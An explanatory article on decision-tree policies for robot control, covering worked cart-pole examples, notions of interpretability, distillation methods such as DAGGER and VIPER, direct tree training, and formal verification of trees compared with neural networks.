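# Decision-tree policies for inspecting, verifying and debugging learned robot behaviour

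## What is a decision-tree policy, and what would it mean to understand one?

A decision-tree policy is a set of branching tests that controls a robot, or any other machine that acts in steps. Each test compares one measured quantity, such as an angle or the distance to an obstacle, with a fixed number, and every branch ends in an action. Learned robot behaviour is more often stored in a neural network, as thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read. Researchers use trees because an engineer can print a small one, check it line by line and change a line that looks wrong. They either train the tree directly or build it to imitate a trained network, called the expert, in a process called distillation. Whether a person who has the tree understands the robot depends on what "understand" means.

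### States, actions and rewards

Most learned control policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the robot and its software) improves by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formulation, the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state, which is a list of values for named quantities, or features. It takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The policy, π, maps each state to an action, written π(s) = a, though some policies give each action a probability instead.

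Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time. In the usual form, which Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, also use, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between two actions' Q-values is how much return the agent can expect to lose by taking the worse one, so the choice hardly matters when the values are nearly equal.

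Cart-pole is the field's standard small example. A cart slides left or right along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving under it. The state has four features: the cart's position p and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ (zero when upright, negative when it leans left) and angular velocity ω. The agent can push the cart left or right. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) uses a version in which the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, and the run ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen.

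### A tree with two tests

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, controlled a simulated cart-pole with a very small tree. They trained a neural network, distilled it, and pruned the redundant nodes by hand. The slides by Schilling and colleagues show the result, with angles in radians:

```
θ ≤ -0.014 ?
├── yes: push left                  (leaf A)
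└── no:  ω ≤ -0.201 ?
         ├── yes: push left         (leaf B)
         └── no:  push right        (leaf C)
```

The root is the test at the top. A leaf is a node that holds an action instead of a test, and the depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. This tree has five nodes (two tests and three leaves) and a depth of two. Both tests are axis-aligned splits, which means each compares a single feature with a threshold. To find the action for a state, one starts at the root, goes left if the test is true and right if it is false, and repeats until reaching a leaf. The tests along the way form the decision path.

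In one example state, the cart stands still at the centre of the track, and the pole leans slightly right (θ = 0.02, a little over one degree) but is swinging back to the left (ω = -0.25). The root test is false because 0.02 is greater than -0.014. The next test is true, since -0.25 is less than -0.201, and the path ends at leaf B, push left. Pushing left accelerates the pole towards the right, which slows its swing. The software consults the tree every 0.02 seconds. According to the cart's equations of motion, ω will have risen above -0.201 by the next check, so the next action is a push to the right. Such rapid switching is normal for this controller.

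Each leaf also corresponds to a region of the state space, the set of all states that end there. Axis-aligned splits make every such region a box, possibly one with no limit on some sides. With the angle running from left to right and the angular velocity from bottom to top, the three boxes look like this:

```
                    θ = -0.014
                        |
      A: push left      |     C: push right
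                        |
                        |--------------------- ω = -0.201
                        |
                        |     B: push left
                        |
```

The drawing needs only two of the four dimensions because the tree doesn't test the cart's position or velocity. From this alone, an engineer can see a limitation in the rule, since nothing in it brings the cart back to the middle of the track. The boxes are also lopsided, as an upright, motionless pole is in region C and gets a push to the right, although the task is symmetric.

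A person writing the rule by hand would probably draw a different boundary. *Cascading decision trees* are a variant that first combines raw features into new ones, and *CDT* (2020) reports that such a tree came close to a well-known cart-pole heuristic, which pushes left if wθ + ω is negative, for some weight w, and right otherwise. The heuristic's boundary is a slanted line in the drawing. It weighs lean against swing, so it can push right when the pole leans left but is swinging fast to the right. The two-test tree pushes left whenever θ is at or below -0.014, however fast the pole is returning. Axis-aligned boxes can follow a slanted line only in steps, and a closer fit takes more boxes.

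### The same task in a neural network

For comparison, Vos and Verwer trained networks with two layers of 64 artificial neurons each. With four inputs and two outputs, such a network has 4,610 weights and biases. Finding its action for the state traced above means multiplying the four features by 256 weights, adding the biases, passing the 64 sums through a curved function, multiplying the results by another 4,096 weights, and continuing in this way to the two outputs. The action with the larger output is chosen. This takes almost 4,500 multiplications, while the tree needs two comparisons. The cart-pole network in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) was larger still, with 38,531 trainable parameters.

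The network is hard to understand both because it involves more arithmetic and because a single weight has no meaning on its own. A weight's effect on the action depends on the other weights and on the state, whereas the -0.014 in the tree is simply an angle.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which fifteen participants received cart-pole policies as a tree, a list of if-then rules and a simplified network, and worked out by hand what each would do in five sample states. They finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable and usable. Silva and colleagues had already made the network much easier to work through by removing the curved functions and reducing the weights to a simple on-or-off form. When participants saw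 the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task. The study is small and compares only time and ratings, so it supports the claim that a small tree is easier to work through than a network, but it does not test whether participants understood the policy as a whole.

### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed separate names for the possible meanings. Three of these meanings concern transparency, or how a model works.

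*Simulatability* is transparency of the entire model. In the strict version, a person can contemplate the whole model at once. In the more practical version, a person can take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton noticed that a tree can meet the practical version without meeting the strict one, because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of a path. The largest tree in the work of Schilling and colleagues, which steers a simulated quadrotor drone, has 177 nodes but a depth of 10. Anyone can work out one of its actions with at most ten comparisons, but holding all 89 leaves in mind is much harder.

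*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive explanation. A test such as θ ≤ -0.014 easily meets this requirement if it is enough to translate it as "the pole leans left by at least about 0.8 degrees". It does less well if the explanation must also cover why the threshold is -0.014 and not zero. Decomposability also depends on the features. If the labels were replaced by "feature 3" and "feature 4", the tree would be just as easy to compute, but a reader would learn almost nothing about poles from it.

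*Algorithmic transparency*, as Lipton defines it, is a property of the learning procedure, not the finished model. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep learning has no comparable guarantee. Later papers often use the term more loosely. Topin and colleagues apply it to trees because people can verify them, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to any model whose path from input to output can be inspected. The difference matters for distilled trees. The cart-pole tree is completely open from input to output, but it does not meet Lipton's definition because it was produced using a deep network, an imitation procedure and some pruning by hand.

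Being a tree therefore doesn't guarantee any of these properties. A tree is simulatable if it is small, and decomposable if its features mean something to the reader. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) similarly says that trees imitating a ship-docking controller remain decomposable even when they grow big, but are simulatable only if they are shallow and have understandable inputs. Lipton suggested that a deep tree could even be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) recounts an old example from chess, in which experts struggled to understand a program even though a complex decision tree explained it in full.

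Some later accounts treat the three properties as levels, each including the ones below it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, a simulatable model is by definition also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's version, which keeps the properties separate, is more useful for robots because it accounts for the tree with anonymous features, which a person can compute perfectly and still not understand.

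### Four things people want from a readable policy

Lipton's terms describe models. The people who inspect a robot have tasks, and "interpretable" runs at least four of them together.

One way to understand a decision-tree policy is to trace a single decision after the fact. For example, the policy pushed the cart left because the pole was not leaning left beyond the threshold but was swinging left faster than 0.201 radians per second. These conditions form the decision path, which fully explains the policy's choice. The path also shows that a slower swing would have led to a push to the right. The work of tracing a decision grows with the length of the path and hardly depends on the rest of the tree.

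Predicting the action in a new state is a different task, but people who can see the tree do it the same way, by following the branches from root to leaf. Silva's participants did this, as did those in *ReShap* (2026). In that study, 50 people saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a tree and had to infer the tree's action, while the researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust. A good score in such a test shows that people can execute the tree. A person standing beside a robot has no tree in view, so they can predict what it will do next only if they have remembered or generalised something.

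Grasping the whole policy means being able to say what it does in fewer words than the tree itself. Vos and Verwer do this for a cart-pole tree with four paths. If the pole leans and turns to the same side, the cart moves to that side; if it leans one way and turns the other, the cart keeps moving towards the side where the pole is. For a harder version, in which the pole starts out hanging down and the cart must swing it up, they trained a tree with at most 32 leaves, which they say might be too large to interpret completely. They could still explain that near either end of the track, the cart heads back to the centre unless the pole is about to fall outward, and that the branches for the two ends mirror each other. They did not analyse the middle region, where the balancing happens. A tree can therefore be decomposable, and partly summarised, without anyone grasping the whole policy.

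A person can fully understand the policy without understanding the robot's behaviour. Roth and colleagues write that a reasonably sized tree with labelled attributes lets a person understand a policy's behaviour without watching it run. This is true of individual actions, but whether the pole stays up depends on how the tree and the physics interact over hundreds of decisions, and the five-node tree in the running example doesn't model the physics.

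Such questions call for the remaining task, proving a property by machine. Schilling and colleagues proved that, from a specified set of starting states, their tree keeps the pole's angle within 0.06 radians indefinitely. Nobody could see this by reading the tree. Such a proof doesn't require a readable tree either, since the same method handled the 177-node quadrotor tree, which they describe as too large to depict, over a limited flight. Simple structure tends to make a tree easier both for people to read and for a proof tool to handle, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

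### The tree that acts and the tree that explains

All of this assumes that the tree controls the robot, which is often not the case. Researchers fit a surrogate tree to a neural network to explain it, but the network still chooses the actions. In his survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières lists ten works that learn a decision-tree policy directly and seventeen that build a tree as a surrogate, which makes trees the most common form of surrogate in the field.

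The labels can mislead because they often describe how a tree was produced rather than what it does. Schilling and colleagues call trees surrogates for neural networks, but in their experiments the distilled tree receives the state and returns the action, so it is the controller. For inspection, it matters whether the tree or the network controls the motors.

Suppose the cart-pole tree were only a surrogate for the network controlling the cart. The tree always pushes left when θ is at or below -0.014, but the network might push right in part of that region, say when the pole is already swinging back fast. The tree would then describe the cart's behaviour incorrectly. A property that holds for every action of the tree carries over to the network only on states where the two agree. The usual measure of agreement is fidelity, the share of sampled states in which they choose the same action.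 At fifty decisions a second, a fidelity of 99 per cent still allows a disagreement every two seconds on average. Fidelity also does not show where the disagreements fall, and they may fall in the rare states that an inspector cares about most.

*ReShap* shows how easy it is to confuse a surrogate with the policy it is meant to explain. Its human study used a tree chosen partly because it outperformed the original network policy, which means the two behave differently. Participants' answers counted as correct when they matched the tree, so even a perfect score would establish only that people understood the surrogate.

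Whether the tree is the policy or only a surrogate for it also matters for repairs. Roth and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner goes on a diet and, instead of waiting for the robot to relearn its habits, opens the settings and edits the relevant part of its policy. This works because in their method the tree is the policy at every stage of training. Editing a surrogate would change the explanation but not how the robot cooks.

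Using the tree itself to control the robot removes the mismatch, but any errors the tree made in copying its expert then affect the robot's behaviour. The loss in performance can be severe. Silva and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to recorded decisions of their best cart-pole policy. That policy scored the full 500 points, but the tree averaged 66 when it controlled the cart.

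## How is a tree trained to control a robot, and how much performance is lost?

Most research on training trees tries to avoid losses like that one. Some methods improve how the tree copies the expert, while others train the tree directly on the task, without an expert. On cart-pole, a small tree trained either way can now match a neural network. On harder robot tasks, the tree usually has to be very large to avoid earning clearly less reward than the network.

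### Why gradient descent does not work on a tree

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. This only works if the score responds smoothly to small changes, and a tree's score does not. If the angle threshold in the two-test cart-pole tree moves from -0.014 to -0.0141, the action changes only for states whose angle lies between those two numbers. A batch of recorded states will probably contain none, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. If the threshold moves far enough to cross a recorded state, the action there switches abruptly from right to left. The choice of feature can't be adjusted gradually either, because there is nothing halfway between testing the pole's angle and testing its velocity.

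A change near the root can also disrupt everything below it. Marton, Grams and colleagues note in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) that this is especially troublesome in reinforcement learning, where the training data shift as the policy changes.

Standard software usually builds trees with CART (short for "classification and regression trees"), which starts from a table of examples with correct answers. It tries thresholds on every feature, keeps the split that best separates the answers, and repeats this within each resulting group until the answers in a leaf agree or the tree reaches a size limit. CART is fast, but it needs correct answers, and reinforcement learning provides only rewards. The action a trained expert would take in each state can serve as the correct answer.

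### Why recorded decisions are not enough

The simplest way to copy an expert is to let it control the robot, record each state and action, and run CART on the recording. This treats each decision as independent, although each action affects the next state. A wrong push can tilt the pole to an angle that the expert would never have allowed. The recording contains no examples at that angle, so the tree uses the action of whichever leaf the state falls in, and the next push may be wrong too. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes such errors as cascading over time.

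As a rough calculation, suppose a tree picks the wrong action in 1 per cent of the states the expert visits. If mistakes didn't affect which states the robot visited next, a 500-step run would contain five of them on average. If a single mistake put the robot in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, it would spend an average of about 400 steps there. Real tasks fall between these extremes because robots can often recover.

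### DAGGER: asking the expert about the tree's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAGGER, for "dataset aggregation". The learner controls the robot, and the program records the action the expert would have taken in each state the learner reached. It adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new learner on the whole collection and repeats the process. If a tree lets the pole swing out to 0.15 radians, the next tree's training data will include the expert's action at 0.15 radians.

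In the general version, expert and learner share control. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that gathers data in round t as

πₜ = βₜπ* + (1 − βₜ)π̂ₜ

where π* is the expert, π̂ₜ is the current learner and βₜ is the share of control that the expert keeps. A common choice is to set β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so that the expert provides the first recording and the learner gathers all later data.

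Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAGGER on a racing game, where the expert was a human, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. A neural network is a more convenient expert than a person because it can label any number of states immediately.

DAGGER's mathematical guarantee requires a "no-regret" learner, one whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy it could have chosen in hindsight. According to *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), no known tree-learning algorithm has this property. DAGGER still tends to work with trees, and people who use it this way rely on that instead of the guarantee.

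### VIPER: giving more weight to critical states

DAGGER also gives every disagreement with the expert equal weight. Either push will do when the pole is nearly upright and still, but the wrong push when it is about to fall ends the run. A small tree can't copy the expert in every state, so its performance depends on which states it gets right.

Bastani and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the expert's Q-values to give every state a weight:

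weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expert's expected return, and the subtracted term is the return after the worst available action. The weight is therefore the largest loss in return that a single wrong action could cause in that state.

Suppose the program has collected 100 cart-pole states. In 95 of them the pole is nearly upright, and the expected return is 90 after the better push and 89 after the worse one, so the weight is 1. In the other five the pole is close to falling, and the expected returns are 60 and 1, so the weight is 59. VIPER builds a new training set by drawing states with probability proportional to their weight. On average, the five critical states make up about 76 per cent of the draws (295/390), instead of 5 per cent.

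This changes which tree CART prefers. For example, the size limit might leave a choice between tree A, which is wrong only in the five critical states, and tree B, which is wrong only in ten of the ordinary ones. A has the lower error rate on the original data, at 5 per cent against 10, but on the reweighted data its error rate is 76 per cent and B's is under 3 per cent.

The full procedure has five steps:

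1. Let the current policy control the robot for several runs. This is the expert in the first round and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Record the expert's action for every state visited, and add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, using the weights.
4. Fit a tree to it with CART.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees, and keep the best.

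When an expert learns action probabilities and has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. It therefore gives a high weight to states with an action the expert would almost never take.

The weight is exact when there are two actions, but it can be too high when there are more. If two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight, and a tree that picks a different good action from the one in its training data still counts as wrong. VIPER may then add splits to distinguish between the two good actions, which doesn't improve the robot's performance.

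Bastani and colleagues also compared what can be proved about weighted and unweighted copying. In DAGGER's bound, the copy's shortfall in total reward grows with u × T × ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the training error and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If one mistake can lose all later reward, as when the pole falls, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T². With weighted errors, the bound no longer includes u, so it grows with T rather than T², as long as the copy is accurate in critical states. The proof doesn't cover trees, for the same reason as before.

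### What VIPER achieved

The main test was the Atari game Pong. Bastani and colleagues gave the tree a short list of quantities, such as the ball's position and the paddle's velocity, instead of the screen image. The expert was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, and it won every point, for a perfect score of 21. After 80 rounds, VIPER produced a tree that also scored 21 with 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as for 21, and DAGGER needed 3,459.

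Simpler tasks needed much smaller trees. A toy version of Pong took 31 nodes. On a cart-pole task with runs of 200 steps, a tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward.

The hardest task was half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose joints take continuous torques rather than one of a few set actions. The tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4 per cent, but it had 9,757 nodes. That is too many for a person to read, though Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify.

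Later tests of small trees found that VIPER's weighting helped less than it had in Pong, where VIPER had a tenfold advantage. Marton and colleagues compared VIPER with a simpler DAGGER-style method on a cart-pole task with runs of 500 steps. With a depth limit of five, VIPER scored 457 and the simpler method 446; with a limit of eight, they scored 480 and 476. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, VIPER was slightly worse at both depths.

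A tree's performance also depends on the expert it copies. Vos and Verwer reported an average score of only 367 for VIPER on the 500-step cart-pole task. Marton and colleagues cite this as evidence that VIPER does worse than its original results suggested, but the network it was copying averaged just 306. On a navigation task in a three-dimensional grid, the Q-network and the tree copied from it both scored 0, while a network trained by another method scored 53.

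A high-scoring expert can be hard to copy. Marton and colleagues trained cart-pole networks with two algorithms, and both scored a perfect 500. Trees of depth eight distilled from these networks averaged 476 for one algorithm and 223 for the other. They suspect that the second algorithm's policies were less settled, but they did not test this.

### Agreement with the expert is not the same as reward

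Bastani and colleagues constructed a case where choosing the copy with the highest fidelity, meaning the one that agrees with the expert most often, picks the wrong policy. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor. A side exit just before the left end gives a reward of T, the number of steps allowed, and the right end gives slightly less. The expert walks left and takes the side exit. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the exit, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A copy that always goes right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere.

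With T = 30 and a right-hand reward of 29.5, the formulas give the first copy 97 per cent fidelity and no reward, and the second copy 3 per cent fidelity and a reward of 29.5. The example is artificial, but the same problem appears in ordinary training.

In *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Cichocki (2025) used DAGGER to train trees to copy neural networks that control simulated robots. One task was a version of cart-pole in which the force can take any value within a range and a perfect score is 10,000. Two trees from the same training run had similar structures and copied the network's forces with similarly low error, but one scored 10,000 and the other, from a few rounds later, scored 597.

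According to Cichocki, a good tree can cause DAGGER to train a worse one next. A good tree keeps the pole upright for the whole run, so it adds thousands of ordinary states to the data and almost no states in which the pole is close to falling. The next tree fits the ordinary states well but fails when the pole is about to fall. Its failures then add the missing examples to the data, and performance recovers. Such methods therefore test every tree and keep the best rather than the last.

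Cichocki points out that a human expert looking at the two similar trees could easily approve the bad one. A low copying error wouldn't reveal the problem, and reading the tree might not either, so inspectors have to run the trees on the task.

### MSVIPER: examples from several scenarios

A real robot faces more varied situations than a controller balancing a pole on a cart. In *MSVIPER* ("multiple scenario" VIPER), Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) adapted VIPER for wheeled robots that navigate around people and obstacles. They trained a neural network in a series of increasingly difficult simulated environments, then collected examples of its decisions from all of them. This was meant to make dangerous moments, such as an imminent collision, more likely to appear in the data.

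For indoor navigation, the state has 213 features. Most of them say whether there is an obstacle in a particular cell around the robot, at the current moment and the two before it. The results in simulation, with reward averaged per time step, were:

| Task | Policy | Reward | Nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Network | 0.29 | – | – |
| | VIPER, one scenario | 0.23 | 2,651 | 25 |
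| | MSVIPER | 0.30 | 411 | 16 |
| Find and follow a person | Network | 0.464 | – | – |
| | VIPER, one scenario | 0.097 | 2,073 | 22 |
| | MSVIPER | 0.19 | 1,681 | 20 |

In obstacle avoidance, MSVIPER's tree performed as well as the network and had less than a sixth as many nodes as single-scenario VIPER's tree. In the other task, the robot has to leave a room, find a person in a white shirt and follow them around a warehouse. MSVIPER's tree earned twice the reward of single-scenario VIPER's in that task, but only 41 per cent of the network's.

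One possible reason is that MSVIPER's published algorithm never lets the tree control the robot during training. The expert controls it in every round, so the data lack examples of what the expert would do after the tree's own mistakes. DAGGER was designed to solve this problem. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that MSVIPER may have this problem, but they did not test whether it explains the poor result. The task may instead be too complicated for a tree of that size.

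MSVIPER's trees also ran on real robots, indoors among moving people and outdoors on rough ground. The outdoor trees performed much like the network. MSVIPER was designed so that its trees could be edited later, and some needed edits to stop the robot from freezing or swerving.

### Training the tree on the task itself

Even perfect copying has a limitation, because the best small tree may follow a different strategy from the best policy of any size. Topin and colleagues showed this with a simulated road. One lane gives slightly less reward but is always safe, and the other two give more but have potholes. An expert with no size limit changes lanes at the right places. A shallow tree can't represent all those places, so a tree trained with VIPER to copy the expert hits potholes. The best shallow tree stays in the safe lane, a strategy the expert doesn't demonstrate.

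Several methods therefore train the tree directly on rewards.

*Conservative Q-Improvement* grows a tree during reinforcement learning. It begins with a single leaf, so the robot treats all states alike. Each leaf stores estimates of the return for each action and for a list of possible splits. The program splits a leaf only if the expected gain in reward, adjusted for how often the robot visits that leaf, exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a split occurs, then jumps back up.

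In a simulation where a robot drives to a goal around obstacles, Roth and colleagues trained trees that averaged 20 nodes and a reward of -18.6. An older tree-growing method averaged 194 nodes and -75.7. When they tuned their method for size instead, it produced seven-node trees that did almost as well in nine of ten attempts and failed in the other. Their comparison did not include a neural network, so it doesn't show how much reward is lost by using a tree. Vos and Verwer criticise the method because it can never undo a bad split.

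*Iterative bounding MDPs*, from Topin and colleagues, make building the tree part of the robot's task. At first the agent has only the possible range of each feature. It can either take a normal action, such as pushing left, or test a feature, such as whether the pole's angle is below some value, for a small penalty. The result narrows that feature's range. After a normal action, the ranges reset. Because the agent's choices depend only on the results so far, its policy is exactly equivalent to a tree, even though a neural network learns it. The penalty keeps the tree small by discouraging unnecessary tests.

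On cart-pole with a depth limit of two, this method scored between 198.7 and 200 out of 200, and VIPER scored 200. On the pothole road, the method's best version scored 49.2 out of 50, and VIPER scored 46.3. All the test tasks were small. Marton and colleagues say that the added questions make learning harder and that the method may scale poorly.

Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, works without a gradient through the tree by repeatedly fitting new trees. Each round runs the current tree, estimates which actions did better than expected, shifts the action probabilities slightly towards them, and fits a new tree to the result. Across 17 tasks with a limit of 16 leaves, DTPO and VIPER each won on some. DTPO doesn't need an expert, and it scored 49 on the grid task, where VIPER copied a bad expert and scored 0. On a pendulum task DTPO did much worse than VIPER, scoring -628 against -207. Each round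 also needs a large batch of experience, usually 10,000 steps, or the new tree loses what the old one could do.

### Making trees work with gradients

Other researchers make the tree smooth enough for gradient descent. Silva and colleagues trained *soft* trees, in which each test combines several features and sends the state down both branches with different weights. Soft trees learn well but are hard to read, so a program converts them into ordinary trees after training. This conversion can greatly reduce performance. In tests by Marton and colleagues, the soft trees' score on cart-pole fell from 500 to 128 after conversion.

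*Interpretable continuous control trees* reduce this loss with a better conversion technique. Each leaf can also hold a short formula, so that a car's steering angle, for example, can vary smoothly within the leaf's region. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) report performance competitive with deep networks on six control tasks, four of them involving driving. They also used such a tree to control one of 14 small robot cars on a figure-eight track. The formulas keep the tree small but make each leaf harder to understand. A follow-up, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), extends the driving tests but says that end users may not be able to interpret a continuous output such as a steering angle, and that harder tasks may need larger trees.

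SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, uses an ordinary tree with axis-aligned splits throughout training. The robot always acts on hard yes-or-no tests. To get a usable gradient for improving the tree, the program treats each test as a smooth curve, a technique called a straight-through operator. The tree needs no conversion after training, so people read the same tree that the program optimised. A neural network helps estimate returns during training but does not control the robot.

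The average scores on five standard control tasks were:

| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Converted soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot (two-link swing-up) | -72 | -80 | -75 | -205 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 96 | -10 |
| Pendulum | -191 | -323 | -854 | -1,343 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | -57 | -150 | -221 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant branches were removed, while the distilled trees averaged 292. Training took about as long as it does for a network. Marton and colleagues describe the method as free of "information loss", which is accurate in the sense that nothing is lost in conversion, but the tree can still perform worse than a network. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL scored highest among the ordinary trees but almost 300 points below the network.

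### Where trees still fall short

Trees tend to do well on tasks that have few features, or where a good strategy depends on clear yes-or-no conditions. In one grid world, where a tree can test whether a particular square contains lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the network scored 0.76. Marton and colleagues warn that their method may not be ideal when the environment models physical relationships, which is the case for most robot tasks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats their results and the view that trees suit categorical environments best.

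Physical control is difficult for trees because the right action often changes gradually with several quantities at once, and a tree needs many leaves to approximate that. In Cichocki's results, twelve leaves were enough to match the network on the continuous cart-pole and on a simulated swimming robot with eight features and two motors. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot with eleven features and three motors, the network scored 3,766. Trees with fewer than 50 leaves all scored below 1,000, and a thousand leaves raised the score only to about 3,000. Hopper's extra features may not fully explain the gap, since a run also ends as soon as the robot falls.

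Some losses don't appear in the reward. In the cart-pole task, a tree can earn a perfect score while the pole constantly wobbles, because the task only requires the pole not to fall. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a distilled tree does not hold the pole at zero as the network does, so in addition to the score, the paper measures how far the pole strays from upright and how often the force changes direction. On a physical machine, rapid changes of direction could cause vibration and wear.

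## Why is a tree easier to check than a neural network?

A proof about a policy has to cover every state in some set, usually an infinite one. The solution is to group the states that the policy treats alike and check each group once. In a decision tree, these groups are the leaf regions, which a program can read directly from the tree. A neural network also divides states into groups, but there may be astronomically many, and finding them takes work.

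### Boxes and linear pieces

An axis-aligned tree with L leaves divides the state space into L boxes, each completely defined by a lower and an upper limit on each feature. To find which actions the tree can take in a given range of states, a program only has to compare that range with each leaf's limits.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the two-test cart-pole tree always pushes right when the pole leans right and is swinging further right, so that θ and ω are both above zero. Leaf A contains only states with θ at or below -0.014, and leaf B only states with ω at or below -0.201. Two comparisons therefore show that all of the infinitely many states with θ and ω above zero belong to leaf C, which pushes right.

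The tree's branches also save work when a program sends a whole set of states through the tree, as Schilling explains in *Verification of AI-controlled systems* (2023). For example, if the set contains the states in which all four features lie between -0.05 and 0.05, the root test splits it at θ = -0.014. To the right of the split, ω is at least -0.05, so the test ω ≤ -0.201 is false for every state there and the program can ignore leaf B.

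Much of the research on verifying neural networks deals with neurons called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). The network computes a single linear formula until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the formula. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and each can have its own formula on its own piece of the state space.

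*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that warn aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. Most of these can never occur, because all the neurons depend on the same five inputs, but a program has to find out which ones can. Katz and colleagues also showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst case.

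By contrast, even VIPER's 9,757-node tree for half-cheetah has only 4,879 boxes, which is a short list for a computer.

### How far a decision is from changing

Sensors are never exact, so it is useful to know whether a small error could change the policy's action. Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust in a state s₀ if it takes the same action in every state whose features each differ from those of s₀ by at most ε (that is, every state within distance ε in the L∞ norm). The largest such ε is the robustness radius.

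A tree's action can change only if the state moves into a leaf with a different action, so the radius is the distance to the nearest such leaf. If a leaf's box has the limits lᵢ and uᵢ for feature i, then:

distance(s₀, leaf) = maxᵢ max(lᵢ − s₀ᵢ, s₀ᵢ − uᵢ, 0)

radius(s₀) = the smallest distance(s₀, leaf) among leaves whose action differs from π(s₀)

The distance is a maximum because every feature has to fall within its limits, so ε must be large enough for the feature furthest outside its limits.

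In the running example, a state with θ = 0.02 and ω = 0.1 belongs to leaf C, where the action is to push right. To reach leaf A, θ has to fall to -0.014, a change of 0.034. To reach leaf B, ω has to fall to -0.201, a change of 0.301. The action at both leaves is to push left, so the radius is the smaller change, 0.034. Errors of less than 0.034 in all four features at once cannot change the action.

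If ω is -0.25 instead, the state belongs to leaf B, which pushes left. Leaf A is still 0.034 away, but it doesn't count because it also pushes left. The nearest leaf with a different action is C, where ω is above -0.201, so the radius is 0.049.

These radii mix units. A radius of 0.034 means 0.034 radians (about two degrees) for the angle, 0.034 radians per second for the angular velocity, and 0.034 metres for the cart's position. If one sensor is much noisier than the others, an engineer should rescale the features before computing the radii. A large radius doesn't make the action a good one, since a policy can choose the same wrong action everywhere within it.

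Bastani and colleagues calculate the distance to each leaf with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all linear. Their paper prints "max" where the distance needs "min". As printed, the problem has no finite answer, because any larger ε also satisfies the constraints. The correct form is:

```
minimise    ε        (over all states s and all ε ≥ 0)
subject to  δₙ · s[n] ≤ δₙ · tₙ     for every test n on the path to the leaf
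            |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε          for every feature i
```

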